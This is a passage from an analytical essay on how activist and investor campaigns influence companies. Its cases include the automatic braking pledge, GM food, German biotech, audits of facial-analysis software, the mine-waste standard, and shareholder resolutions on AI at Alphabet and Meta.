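McDonnell worries that campaigning against companies may be so much easier than campaigning for laws that activists never build the lasting movement a law requires. A company that has settled with its critics also has less reason to champion a law, and McDonnell thinks policy solutions need corporate champions.

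The braking pledge offers evidence for both views. Three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 to make automatic braking compulsory. In a letter that May, Consumer Watchdog (2016) accused the agency of negotiating the pledge "behind closed doors" to avert a rule. NHTSA said it had published minutes of the meetings and had also met campaigners. It rejected the petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), partly on the ground that the pledge and safety ratings together would bring substantially similar benefits.

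The petition might not have saved more lives than the pledge. NHTSA said that rules often take six to ten years to reach new vehicles in full. At that pace, a rule begun in 2016 would have arrived between 2022 and 2026, so the pledge was probably as fast, though weaker. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency, argued in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* that voluntary standards protect manufacturers rather than consumers.

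The pledge did not block a law for good. Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule in 2021, and the agency issued one in May 2024. Under the rule, cars must, by September 2029, be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The carmakers' trade association, whose members had kept their promise, sued in January 2025. It called the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

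Meeting the voluntary standard gave carmakers little reason to support a much stricter one. The baby bottle rule, by contrast, required nothing new of companies that already complied. A voluntary standard may therefore make it easier to pass a law that repeats it, but help much less in passing a stricter one.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay the automatic emergency braking deadline until September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. NHTSA's administrator said in Land Line's *NHTSA* that the technology had not progressed as fast as expected. Almost every new car in America now has automatic brakes, but for the next few years no federal rule will require them to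 work better than the 2016 pledge required.

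## What changes when the target makes the technology?

The carmakers could promise automatic brakes without giving up anything they sold. Campaigns often ask more of a technology producer, meaning a company that develops the contested technology rather than buying or reselling it. Home Depot had plenty of other wood to sell when it dropped old-growth timber, but a seed company that has spent years developing a genetically modified soybean may have little to sell instead.

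A producer tends to have a higher concession cost than a retailer because the contested product brings in most of its revenue. Its disruption cost may be lower, since many producers have no consumer brand to damage and sell to buyers who depend on them. A producer also usually knows more about the risks than its critics do, because it runs the tests and keeps the results, and it can dispute an outsider's estimate without publishing its own.

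Producers do sometimes give way, as mining companies did when investors pressed them over mine waste. It also helps campaigners that there are usually few producers. A producer's concession can reach every customer it supplies, including those who have never heard of the campaign, whereas a supermarket's changes only what one chain sells. The main weakness of the argument that a few producers make easy targets is that customers may switch to a rival that still makes the contested version of the product. If a producer with 40 percent of a market stops making that version and its customers all accept the new one, the concession changes 40 percent of the market. If half of them go to a rival for the old version, it changes only 20 percent.

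In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman uses the term "industry opportunity structure" for the features of an industry, such as its brands, competition and supply chains, that make it easy or hard to pressure. She observes that research on social movements had paid little attention to the features of non-state targets. She argues that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason the campaign against genetic engineering did so well in western Europe.

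### Why did Britain reject genetically modified food when America didn't?

*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops to the United States, where opposition emerged along with the technology, though many people assume it began in Europe. But in the late 1990s the movement effectively closed Britain's market to GM food, while a similar campaign in America had a negligible impact, according to *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009).

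British shoppers were at first willing to buy genetically modified (GM) food. In the summer of 1996, Zeneca's tomato paste outsold all its competitors in cans prominently labelled as genetically altered (Mohorčich 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). But news about mad cow disease that March had already damaged trust in official assurances about food. *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a blogger's summary of the 2009 research, describes how the campaign changed later that year. Groups with mass memberships, such as Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace, began to talk about "Frankenfoods" and genetic pollution. They cast the American seed company Monsanto as a villain and launched a consumer campaign to get GM food out of the shops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose in nearly every EU country, including France, where it went from 46 to 65 percent.

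The campaign reached the seed companies through the supermarkets. Iceland Foods, a British chain, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand goods. Virtually every major supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Britain and on the continent then made similar announcements. To keep these customers, processors had to find non-GM ingredients, and so did grain traders and handlers. Farmers, including some outside the EU, then avoided GM seed because they might not be able to sell the harvest. This forced the seed companies to cut back their development and marketing of GM crops.

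Pressure could travel this far because each company depended on the next one down the chain to buy from it. The supermarkets did not depend on the seed companies, because processors could already get conventional ingredients elsewhere. Schurman and Munro's later book, which Mohorčich quotes, calls the supermarkets' position "both very powerful and very vulnerable." Britain's four largest grocers had more than 70 percent of sales, so a few decisions could change what the processors made. But they competed fiercely, often on food quality, and none could safely ignore what shoppers seemed to want.

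European governments were moving in the same direction. A new GM crop needed EU approval, and member states could object or ask for more data. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave sympathetic governments, such as Austria's and Denmark's, access to scientists and papers that suggested higher risks than the companies admitted. One activist recalled that the companies' applications were sketchy and easy to criticise. By 1998 the approval system had stalled, and the resulting moratorium formally lasted until 2004. The supermarkets were therefore only partly responsible for closing the market, but they removed ingredients that were already legal, which a halt to new approvals would not have done.

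In America the four largest grocers had only 27 percent of sales, according to *Reading Summaries (9)*. They tended to side with food manufacturers and biotechnology companies against the campaigners. Their customers trusted regulators more than Europeans did and cared more about price and convenience. By 2006 almost 90 percent of the American soybean crop was genetically modified.

The American exceptions fit the supply-chain explanation rather well. Restaurant and catering chains told farmers they were worried about campaigns over GM french fries, and farmers stopped planting GM potatoes. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz, which sell snacks, baby food and ketchup under well-known brands, dropped GM ingredients in 1999 because they feared a backlash. GM crops did much better as animal feed, corn syrup and cooking oil, where shoppers were less likely to notice them.

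These exceptions are better evidence than the comparison between Britain and America. The two countries differed in their supermarkets, but also in their food culture, trust in regulators and experience of mad cow disease, so we can't tell how much the supermarkets mattered. Schurman and Munro argue that culture is part of how a supply chain works, because it influences what buyers think their customers will tolerate. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any difference between two countries could then count as a difference in industry structure.

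The campaign changed the default practice of Europe's food companies and slowed the technology's spread, but the seed companies kept developing GM crops and selling them outside Europe. Worldwide, farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 185 million in 2016, with about 91 percent of the later total in five countries: the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India.

### Were the campaigners right about safety?

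Scientific bodies have mostly rejected the claim that approved GM crops are dangerous to eat. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on the market posed a greater risk to human health than conventionally bred ones. The World Health Organization says that GM foods on the international market have passed safety assessments and are unlikely to harm human health. Both conclusions cover crops that regulators had already examined, so they don't show that every future GM crop will be safe.

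The National Academies did find one serious agricultural problem. Weeds in many places had evolved resistance to the herbicide sprayed on GM crops designed to survive it. Campaigners also raised objections that no toxicity study could settle, such as those to patents on living things and to the power of a few large companies. Schurman and Munro say in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* that they did not set out to show that either the activists or the industry was right.

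The supermarkets' criterion was based on how breeders had made a crop and, like the "BPA-free" label, didn't measure harm. Mohorčich sees little reason to think that genetic engineering is inherently more dangerous than traditional breeding. The supermarkets could still have been making a sensible commercial decision. They would lose customers if shoppers believed GM food was unsafe, whether or not it was, and they had little to gain from defending an ingredient they could easily replace.

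### How did protest reach decisions inside German drug companies?

Genetic engineering was also used to make medicines, but the German movement had no equivalent of the supermarkets to work through in that industry. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) examines how protest still affected six drug companies between 1980 and 1990: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. The study draws on 295 newspaper articles, company documents, television footage, and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

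By the time parliament passed a law in 1990, Hoechst had a $37 million plant in Frankfurt sitting idle, and both Hoechst and Bayer had moved projects abroad, even though the activists' campaign had failed by the usual measures. A consumer boycott was hardly practical because patients got most of their medicines through doctors and pharmacists. The main shareholders defeated activists' resolutions, and labour leaders saw the activists as a threat to jobs. The law itself permitted many of the practices that activists fundamentally opposed.

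Weber and colleagues explain this by conflicts inside the companies. Executives who championed genetic engineering now risked looking besieged and distracted from the rest of the business. Scientists worried about their reputations, and a former head of research said that some didn't tell their children what they worked on because teachers would criticise them. Some chemists already saw the new methods as a threat to their expertise, and managers of chemical divisions were competing for the same money. Public hostility gave these chemists and managers a respectable argument against the technology, which they could use without agreeing with the activists. Executives in general strongly rejected the activists' claims.

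The protests also made it harder to predict when a plant would open. Activists filed objections, demanded hearings and went to court. In the state of Hesse, where Hoechst was based, a Green environment minister blocked the company's permits until a new government restored them. Boehringer Mannheim got approval for an expansion in conservative Bavaria within a few months, while Hoechst waited at least four years for approval in Frankfurt.

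Delay is especially expensive for a producer racing to release a new product. One drug executive told researchers that, as a rule of thumb, launching a drug a year late reduces its total return by 30 percent, while overspending its development budget by 50 percent reduces it by 10 percent. If a company expected a drug to return $500 million, a campaign that delayed it by a year would cost the company $150 million, even if no customers left.

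The companies reacted differently to this risk because they had different alternatives. Bayer, Hoechst and BASF were also large chemical companies, so their executives could compare an uncertain biotechnology plant with a chemical product that would make money in two or three years. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim concentrated on medicines and regarded biotechnology as the inevitable future of their industry, so they mostly compared one biotechnology project with another. Both firms carried on in Germany and successfully launched products in the 1990s, while the bigger, diversified companies had less success despite their early lead.

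The comparison covers only six companies, and the explanations overlap. The two Boehringer companies had more united boards than the chemical giants, but they also faced weaker protests and friendlier state governments. Local protest did not determine the outcome by itself, since Schering stayed in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and still changed course. It mostly held back from commercial biotechnology in the late 1980s. Then new managers began selling its chemical businesses and redefining it as a drug company, and in 1990 it bought two American biotechnology firms.

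The movement impeded these companies without making their work any safer. Hoechst decided in 1988 to put future biotechnology investments outside Germany, and Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, the same year, but neither move came with a safety criterion. The movement probably harmed patients somewhat as well, since the contested products included insulin made by modified bacteria. According to Mohorčich, modified microbes now make most of the world's insulin, and this has made insulin more widely available.

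### What happened when auditors tested facial-analysis software?

A producer's advantage in knowledge is smaller when outsiders can test its product. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned people and a reasonable balance of men and women. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

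Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best.

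| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not among the three, misclassified 31.4 percent and 22.5 percent of these women. The three companies also became more accurate overall, so the fix gave them a better product to sell.

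The evidence that naming companies made them improve is fairly convincing, since the new versions appeared quickly and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they released theirs. There is weaker evidence that the companies left out escaped pressure to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too, from a worse start. With only three named companies and two unnamed ones, other differences between them could also matter.

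The audit also let outsiders challenge a producer's own figures. IBM used its own replica of the test and reported that the new version of its software had an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. The auditors measured 17 percent. Both figures could be correct, because IBM counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence. The auditors counted every answer, including those given with less confidence.

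The companies had improved at the task that the auditors measured, but that didn't guarantee progress on other tasks. A later government study tested how well 189 facial recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports very small differences between groups for the most accurate algorithms in recent government tests, though most algorithms are still more likely to misidentify women, older people and people with darker skin.

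Inaccuracy was only one of the complaints about facial recognition. People who object to police surveillance may oppose accurate systems even more than inaccurate ones, because accurate systems are more useful to the police.

### Did the limits on police sales last?

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the same industry made a more expensive concession. IBM said it would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. The 2018 audit had given campaigners evidence for their demands, but the timing suggests that the protests did more to bring about these promises.

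Amazon extended its pause "until further notice" in May 2021, as Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. But the pause was narrower than the announcement suggested. For *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms and found wording that limited the pause to criminal investigations. This wording first appeared in a copy from 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement. When it emerged in 2024 that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon replied that the pause covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that the product had many other features.

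Amazon also can't easily tell whether customers obey the limit, even though it makes the technology. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after St. Louis police ran a blurry image of a masked attacker through a facial recognition system. The attack took place six months after Amazon's pause began. Gatlin added Amazon's cloud business to his lawsuit in August 2026, alleging that the system used Rekognition. Amazon told Biometric Update (*Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*) that its terms prohibit this use, but that it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement and so doesn't know exactly what the police did.

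IBM was back in the facial recognition market within three years. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* revealed that the company had signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a national biometrics database. The £54.7 million contract included face matching for immigration and law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*. IBM told TechSpot that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system would not do mass surveillance. Whether that is right depends largely on what "general purpose" means in that commitment, and the term was loose enough to give IBM a good deal of freedom.

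Microsoft, by contrast, added restrictions in 2024, including a worldwide one on police use of real-time facial recognition on mobile devices, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Congress has still not passed the broad federal law that the companies said they wanted. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reports that members were trying again in September with a bill on federal agencies' use of biometric systems.

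Police could buy facial recognition from other suppliers. Detroit's police began using a system from a smaller company, DataWorks Plus, in 2017, so a promise by Amazon or IBM did not take the technology away from them. Their searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025, mainly because people they had wrongly arrested sued the city and a 2024 settlement tightened the rules. In Detroit, pressure on the user seems to have reduced searches in a way that limits by a few producers could not.

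### When can a campaign change a producer?

These cases suggest that a campaign is more likely to change what a technology producer does when:

- buyers can switch to a product that meets the safety criterion without paying much more;
- a few buyers with reputations to protect account for a large share of sales;
- the producer can meet the criterion and still sell its product, or has other profitable things to do with its money;
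- outsiders can test the product and publish results for each company;
- delay is expensive, and campaigners have a way to cause it;
- customers can't easily get the contested version from another supplier, and the producer can't easily move the work to another country.

The list comes from a handful of well-known cases, so it can help identify what to look for but can't be used to calculate the odds. The conditions can also conflict. A producer with other businesses gives up a contested product more readily, as Hoechst did, but it can also fund a longer fight.

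AI developers may be harder to pressure through any one group of customers because they sell to consumers, businesses and states at once. OpenAI, for example, sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals, access to its models to software companies, and services to governments. Losing income from one group may hardly affect income from the others. But a developer often sells versions of the same underlying model to all of them, so if one large customer insisted on a safety test before the developer finished the model, the other customers could benefit too.

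Consumers know AI developers' brands, which makes these companies easier to embarrass than a seed company. Customers can also leave, as some did in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT. But someone who cancels one chatbot usually subscribes to another that works in much the same way, whereas a British shopper who avoided GM soya could buy food made with conventional soya. Switching chatbots helps a campaign for safer AI only if the new developer meets a safety criterion that the old one doesn't.

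Businesses that build AI into their own products are the closest equivalent to the supermarkets. A bank or hospital has a reputation to protect and can write safety tests into its contracts. It may also be able to switch developers, unless it has built too much around one company's model. But developers also sell directly to consumers, so no four customers control access to the public as Britain's grocers did. A campaign would therefore have to win over many more buyers to have a similar effect.

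Governments could be the most useful buyers because they buy in bulk and can also make laws, but a government may want the capability that campaigners object to, as police forces did with face matching. If one developer refuses to supply it, the government can look for another that will. Campaigners who hope to use government purchasing to make AI safer therefore first have to win an argument inside the government about what it wants AI for.

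Developers also differ in what else they could do with their money. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI, which makes them more like the Boehringer companies, while Google has other large businesses, as Bayer did. That should make it easier for Google to give up a controversial AI product, but the German companies' decisions also depended on how executives saw the company. If Google's executives think AI is essential to its future, they will compare one AI project with another and see little reason to stop.

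Outsiders can test a public AI model by asking it questions, much as the auditors tested facial-analysis software. Publishing the results by company gives developers something to compete on, particularly if passing the test also makes the product better. The most serious risks are harder to test this way. Researchers can't responsibly publish everything about how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and a developer can use a powerful new model internally before anyone outside has access to it. The gap between what developers and outsiders know is therefore widest for the models that most worry safety campaigners.

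Delay would hurt AI developers, as it hurt the drug companies, because each is trying to release better models before its rivals. Local opponents of data centres have caused some delays, but developers can build elsewhere, as Hoechst did. For the same reason that delay would hurt, a pause is one of the hardest things a campaign can ask a single developer to accept. A test that the developer can run without losing much time would be far easier to accept, but the campaign would then have to make sure that an unsafe model could fail it.

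## What can institutional investors change?

Institutional investors are organisations that invest money for other people, such as pension funds, insurers and asset managers. They can own part of a technology producer and vote on who runs it, whereas campaigners usually have to reach it through its customers or neighbours. These investors often own part of its competitors too. A pension fund with shares in every large mining company can ask all of them to meet the same safety criterion, so a company that agrees has less reason to fear losing business to one that doesn't.

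### From a letter to a sale

Engagement, in which shareholders ask a company to change a practice, usually begins with a letter. Letters take little effort to write, and companies can easily ignore them. If the company replies, the investors may get a meeting, most likely with its investor relations staff. These staff can introduce investors to the company's experts or block access to them, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), a progress report from a non-profit that scores companies on social issues.

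Investors who fail to persuade a company in private can file a resolution, a proposal that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Most of these resolutions in the US are advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes, though ignoring a majority of its own shareholders is awkward. Voting against directors puts more personal pressure on them. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, 2026).

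Selling the shares is a last resort, because a former shareholder has no vote and no claim to a meeting. Some economists think selling does very little, though people often treat it as the ultimate sanction.

### Does selling hurt the company?

A pension fund that sells its shares takes no money out of the company. The sale can hurt the company mainly by lowering the share price, which makes raising money by issuing new shares more expensive.

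The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2025) argue that when investors sell a company's shares in protest, the price usually falls too little to change what the company does. In their account, the size of the fall depends on how much of all investment money the sellers hold, how large the shunned companies are relative to the market, and how closely their shares move with other shares. If the shares move much like many others, investors who don't object to the company need only a small discount to buy more of them.

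Suppose a divestment campaign raises the return that a company's investors require from 8 to 8.05 percent a year. A $1 billion factory would then have to earn $80.5 million a year instead of $80 million, and few managers would give up a profitable product to avoid that difference.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022) compared selling shares with voting them. Suppose a safer process would cost a company $100 million and spare other people $300 million of harm. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 if shareholders approved it, while everyone else would gain a net $200 million or so. Even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only a millionth of her own, that gain would be worth about $200 to her, so she would vote yes. Voting can therefore work even when most shareholders care only slightly about other people. Selling works well only if nearly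 all investors care a good deal, because otherwise indifferent ones buy the shares.

Selling shares becomes more effective than voting if most shareholders care only about money, because they would vote the safer process down, while selling would still have some effect. The argument for voting also assumes that somebody puts the question to a vote, that the company obeys the result, and that votes are proportional to the money invested, which they aren't at Alphabet and Meta.

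### Do investor coalitions succeed?

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026), in *Coordinated Engagements*, cite both papers for the view that engagement works better than divestment, then study what happens when investors engage together. They examine 31 projects that the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network, started between 2007 and 2015. In these projects, 224 investors approached 960 listed companies in 63 countries about environmental and social issues. An average engagement lasted about two years and involved 26 investors, who worked mostly in private and together typically owned little more than 1 percent of the company.

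PRI had outcomes for 1,077 engagements, of which 52.7 percent succeeded. In many projects, an engagement succeeded if the company's score rose on a set of criteria covering areas such as policy, disclosure and implementation, so publishing a better policy was probably enough. The criteria also varied between projects. Every engagement on corporate climate lobbying succeeded, which Dimson and colleagues attribute to worldwide support for limiting warming. Every engagement in a 2012 project on forests failed because the companies lacked the data the project asked them to report.

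Some of the companies counted in the 52.7 percent would have improved without investors asking them to. The success records cover only companies that investors approached, which already had better environmental and social ratings than their peers, and those with higher ratings were more likely to improve.

Dimson and colleagues also compared two ways of organising a coalition. In 16 of the projects, all the investors had equal responsibilities, while in the other 15, one or more lead investors handled each company with the others' support. Engagements with a lead investor succeeded 72.6 percent of the time, and those without one 32.8 percent. After the researchers accounted for differences between the companies and between the coalitions, the advantage was still 23 to 31 percentage points. Engagements with a lead investor were about 24 percentage points more likely to succeed when that investor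 came from the company's own country.

PRI decided which projects had leaders, so investors could not volunteer to lead only the projects that looked easy. But no project before 2010 had leaders and almost every project after mid-2012 did, so something else that changed over those years could have contributed to the better results. Between 2010 and mid-2012, when PRI used both arrangements, the projects with leaders still did better, though by less, and only three of the 13 projects had leaders.

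Another test covered leaderless projects that happened to include investors who resembled the usual leaders. Their presence made no difference, which suggests that making somebody responsible is what matters. When 26 investors each own a small stake in a company, each has a reason to let the others do the work.

Leading an engagement takes time, but it can bring in business. Investment managers attracted more money from clients after successful engagements, and those with experience of leading attracted even more. This incentive presumably depends on clients approving of the engagements, and would weaken if clients lost interest in responsible investing.

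### The mine-waste standard

Mining produces tailings, a waste of crushed rock, water and chemicals that companies often store behind dams. On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at Vale's mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 or 272 people, depending on the count.

The Church of England Pensions Board set up a coalition of investors to demand safer dams. The Board is small by industry standards. It had about £3.5 billion in January 2022, according to its *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* (2022), but the coalition it led had about 100 members managing $20 trillion.

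The investors also helped write the safety criterion, the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management. The Board and Swedish public pension funds, representing PRI, developed it with the UN Environment Programme and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), a trade body for the largest mining companies. They launched it in August 2020, and ICMM's members committed to it at once.

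In January 2022 the coalition counted 183 companies that had not yet said whether they would adopt the standard. The Board announced that it would vote against the chair of any of these companies in which it held shares, and encouraged other investors to consider doing the same. Adam Matthews, who chairs the coalition, said that a chair who did not treat the dams as a major risk would "pose a risk to us as a shareholder".

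By January 2024, 77 companies had committed to the standard. They made up 51.76 percent of the market value of listed mining companies, according to the Church of England Pensions Board's *Over half the mining sector by market capitalisation now committed to using* (2024). Another 36 were considering the standard or using a similar Canadian one. The remaining 126 companies, with 35 percent of the market value, had given no formal response or were following some other standard.

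It is less clear how far companies have kept their promises. By January 2024, 24 companies had reported whether 238 tailings dams, those whose failure would do the most harm, conformed to the standard. The independent institute meant to oversee audits was not yet formally operating. The 238 dams are also a small fraction of the world's tailings facilities. A public registry still in preparation that month already included more than 14,000, and its compilers expected to add tens of thousands.

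### Was it the investors or the disaster?

The Brumadinho dam collapse would have put pressure on mining companies whatever investors did, because a disaster on that scale gives governments, insurers and the companies' own engineers reasons to want safer dams.

The adoption figures allow a rough estimate of investors' influence. Companies representing 51.76 percent of market value had committed to the standard by January 2024. Of that, 38.15 percentage points came from 24 members of ICMM, the trade body that had helped write the standard. Vale was a member, so these companies had good reason to act even without the coalition. The other 13.61 points came from 53 companies outside ICMM, where the Pensions Board led the engagement. If investors persuaded all 53 and none of the ICMM members, they were responsible for about a quarter of adoption by value and more than two-thirds by number of companies.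 Some of the 53 would presumably have joined anyway once the largest companies had.

This calculation ignores the investors' part in creating the standard. Without them, the trade body might have written something as undemanding as Responsible Care, or nothing. In 2015 a dam at another Brazilian mine, which Vale co-owned, collapsed and killed 19 people, and no comparable global standard followed. But Brumadinho was much deadlier and came only a few years later, so mining companies might have responded differently even without the investors. The disaster probably made companies willing to change, and the investors probably influenced what they agreed to and how widely it spread.

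The effect of the votes against chairs is harder to judge. More companies committed over the next two years, but many still had not responded. Such votes also have little effect where one owner controls the company. Southern Copper and its majority owner, Grupo México, were among the holdouts in 2022. Shareholders also have no direct influence over a mine that belongs to an unlisted company. Mine sites had 12 more collapses between Brumadinho and January 2022, three of them fatal, and the Board noted that some of the 12 happened at unlisted companies.

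A collapsed dam is bad for shareholders as well as the people living below it, which gave the investors one large advantage. Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents for a similar reason. Investors have a harder task when a company profits from a practice and other people bear most of the risk.

### What has the AI coalition won?

In 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance convened the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which began by asking technology companies to publish principles for using AI ethically. By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, along with 14 civil society groups. In the first phase, which lasted about a year and a half from September 2022, investors approached 44 companies, and 19 of them published their first AI principles.

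The coalition has since also asked companies to show who oversees their AI, how they apply their principles to particular products, and how they assess effects on human rights. Of the 76 companies that investors had approached by November 2025, 52 had responded in some way and 31 had agreed to a meeting.

The biggest companies were the least willing to talk to investors. Among the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively, sharing detailed information and giving investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. The other big American cloud companies gave at most a cursory acknowledgement. Investors therefore had the least contact with some of the companies most important to the safety of advanced AI.

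Publishing principles is also an easy concession for a company to make. The World Benchmarking Alliance itself calls it a "safe" disclosure, and found that as more companies published principles, the share of those principles that mention human rights fell from 60 to 53 percent. Companies can also change their principles later, as Alphabet did in 2025 when it removed wording that had ruled out certain weapons and surveillance uses.

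### Did companies change without being asked?

The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that some companies said privately that the coalition had prompted or hastened their decision to publish AI principles. Among the companies it assesses, the number with such principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 71 in September 2024. But ChatGPT came out about two months after the coalition began, giving nearly every technology company a reason to say something about AI.

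Part of the rise also came too early for investors to have caused much of it. Among 100 companies the Alliance had followed since 2020, the number with principles rose from 15 to 30 in a little over a year, ending in early 2023. The coalition was active for only the last few months of that period.

The published totals allow a rough comparison with companies that investors had not approached. Between early 2023 and September 2024, the number of companies with principles rose from 44 to 71 out of 200, an increase of 27. Between 8 and 27 companies other than the coalition's 19 successes published principles in that period, depending on how many of the 19 had done so earlier. So at most about a fifth of the untargeted companies that lacked principles published some during those months, compared with 43 percent of the targets in the first phase.

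That is a sizeable difference, and investors probably caused some of it. But they deliberately chose influential companies, which were also more likely to hear from journalists, regulators and large customers. The comparison also measures only whether a company published a document, not how it builds or tests AI.

### The letter to Alphabet

In April 2026 a group of Alphabet shareholders sent a letter asking to meet its management about governments' use of its cloud services and technology for surveillance. The asset manager Zevin wrote the letter, and 42 organisations and 14 individuals managing a combined $1.15 trillion signed it, Reuters reported. They held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, roughly 0.05 percent of the $4.4 trillion company. A coalition that manages a lot of money has little influence at a company if it invests little of that money there.

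The investors had already filed a resolution to request a report on how gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. Their concerns included Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing deal with the Israeli government. Alphabet replied that it already had strong safeguards and that another report would be "duplicative". Lauren Compere of Boston Common, an asset manager that co-filed the resolution, said the company had turned down repeated chances to talk.

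Shortly before the vote, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, announced that it would back the resolution against management's wishes (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The resolution still won only 6 percent of the vote.

### How founders control the vote

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52.7 percent of the votes, so no resolution can pass if both oppose it. Their majority comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and make up 6.9 percent of Alphabet's shares but 58.9 percent of the votes. Another 45 percent of the shares have no votes.

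Other shareholders dislike this arrangement. In June 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31.1 percent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support among the other shares was 95.9 percent, assuming that all Class B shares voted with the board.

Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes at Meta, which can protect individual directors. John Elkann kept his seat on Meta's board with 82.7 percent of the vote. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that he would have had 44.6 percent without Zuckerberg's votes. The Church of England Pensions Board's threat to vote against chairs would be empty at a company like this. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales' case for voting relies on most investors caring at least slightly about other people, but at Alphabet and Meta the outcome depends largely on whether the two or three founders with extra votes care.

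### Would the AI resolutions pass without the founders?

The table shows percentage support for resolutions on AI and data. The last column excludes Class B votes at Alphabet and Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, assuming they all followed the board's recommendations.

| Company and year | What the resolution concerned | Support | Estimate without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Oversight of data used for AI | 12.2 | 37.6 |
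| Alphabet, 2026 | Misinformation made with AI | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Data privacy and government use | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI in the audit committee's duties | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Meta, 2026 | Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on the use of AI | Over 36 | No controlling founder |

The founders' votes widened the margins against these resolutions, but none would have passed even without those votes, because most other voting shares also backed the board. Apple is a useful check because no founder controls it. The AI proposal there won a little over 36 percent, according to Grogan-Fenn (2026) in *Apple Shareholders Stunted*. That is close to the estimates for the most popular AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta.

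Support for the data proposals has barely changed. The proposal at Alphabet won 12.3 percent in 2025 and 12.2 percent in 2026. At Meta, an earlier proposal on the same subject won 9.93 percent, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and the 2026 proposal won 10.2 percent.

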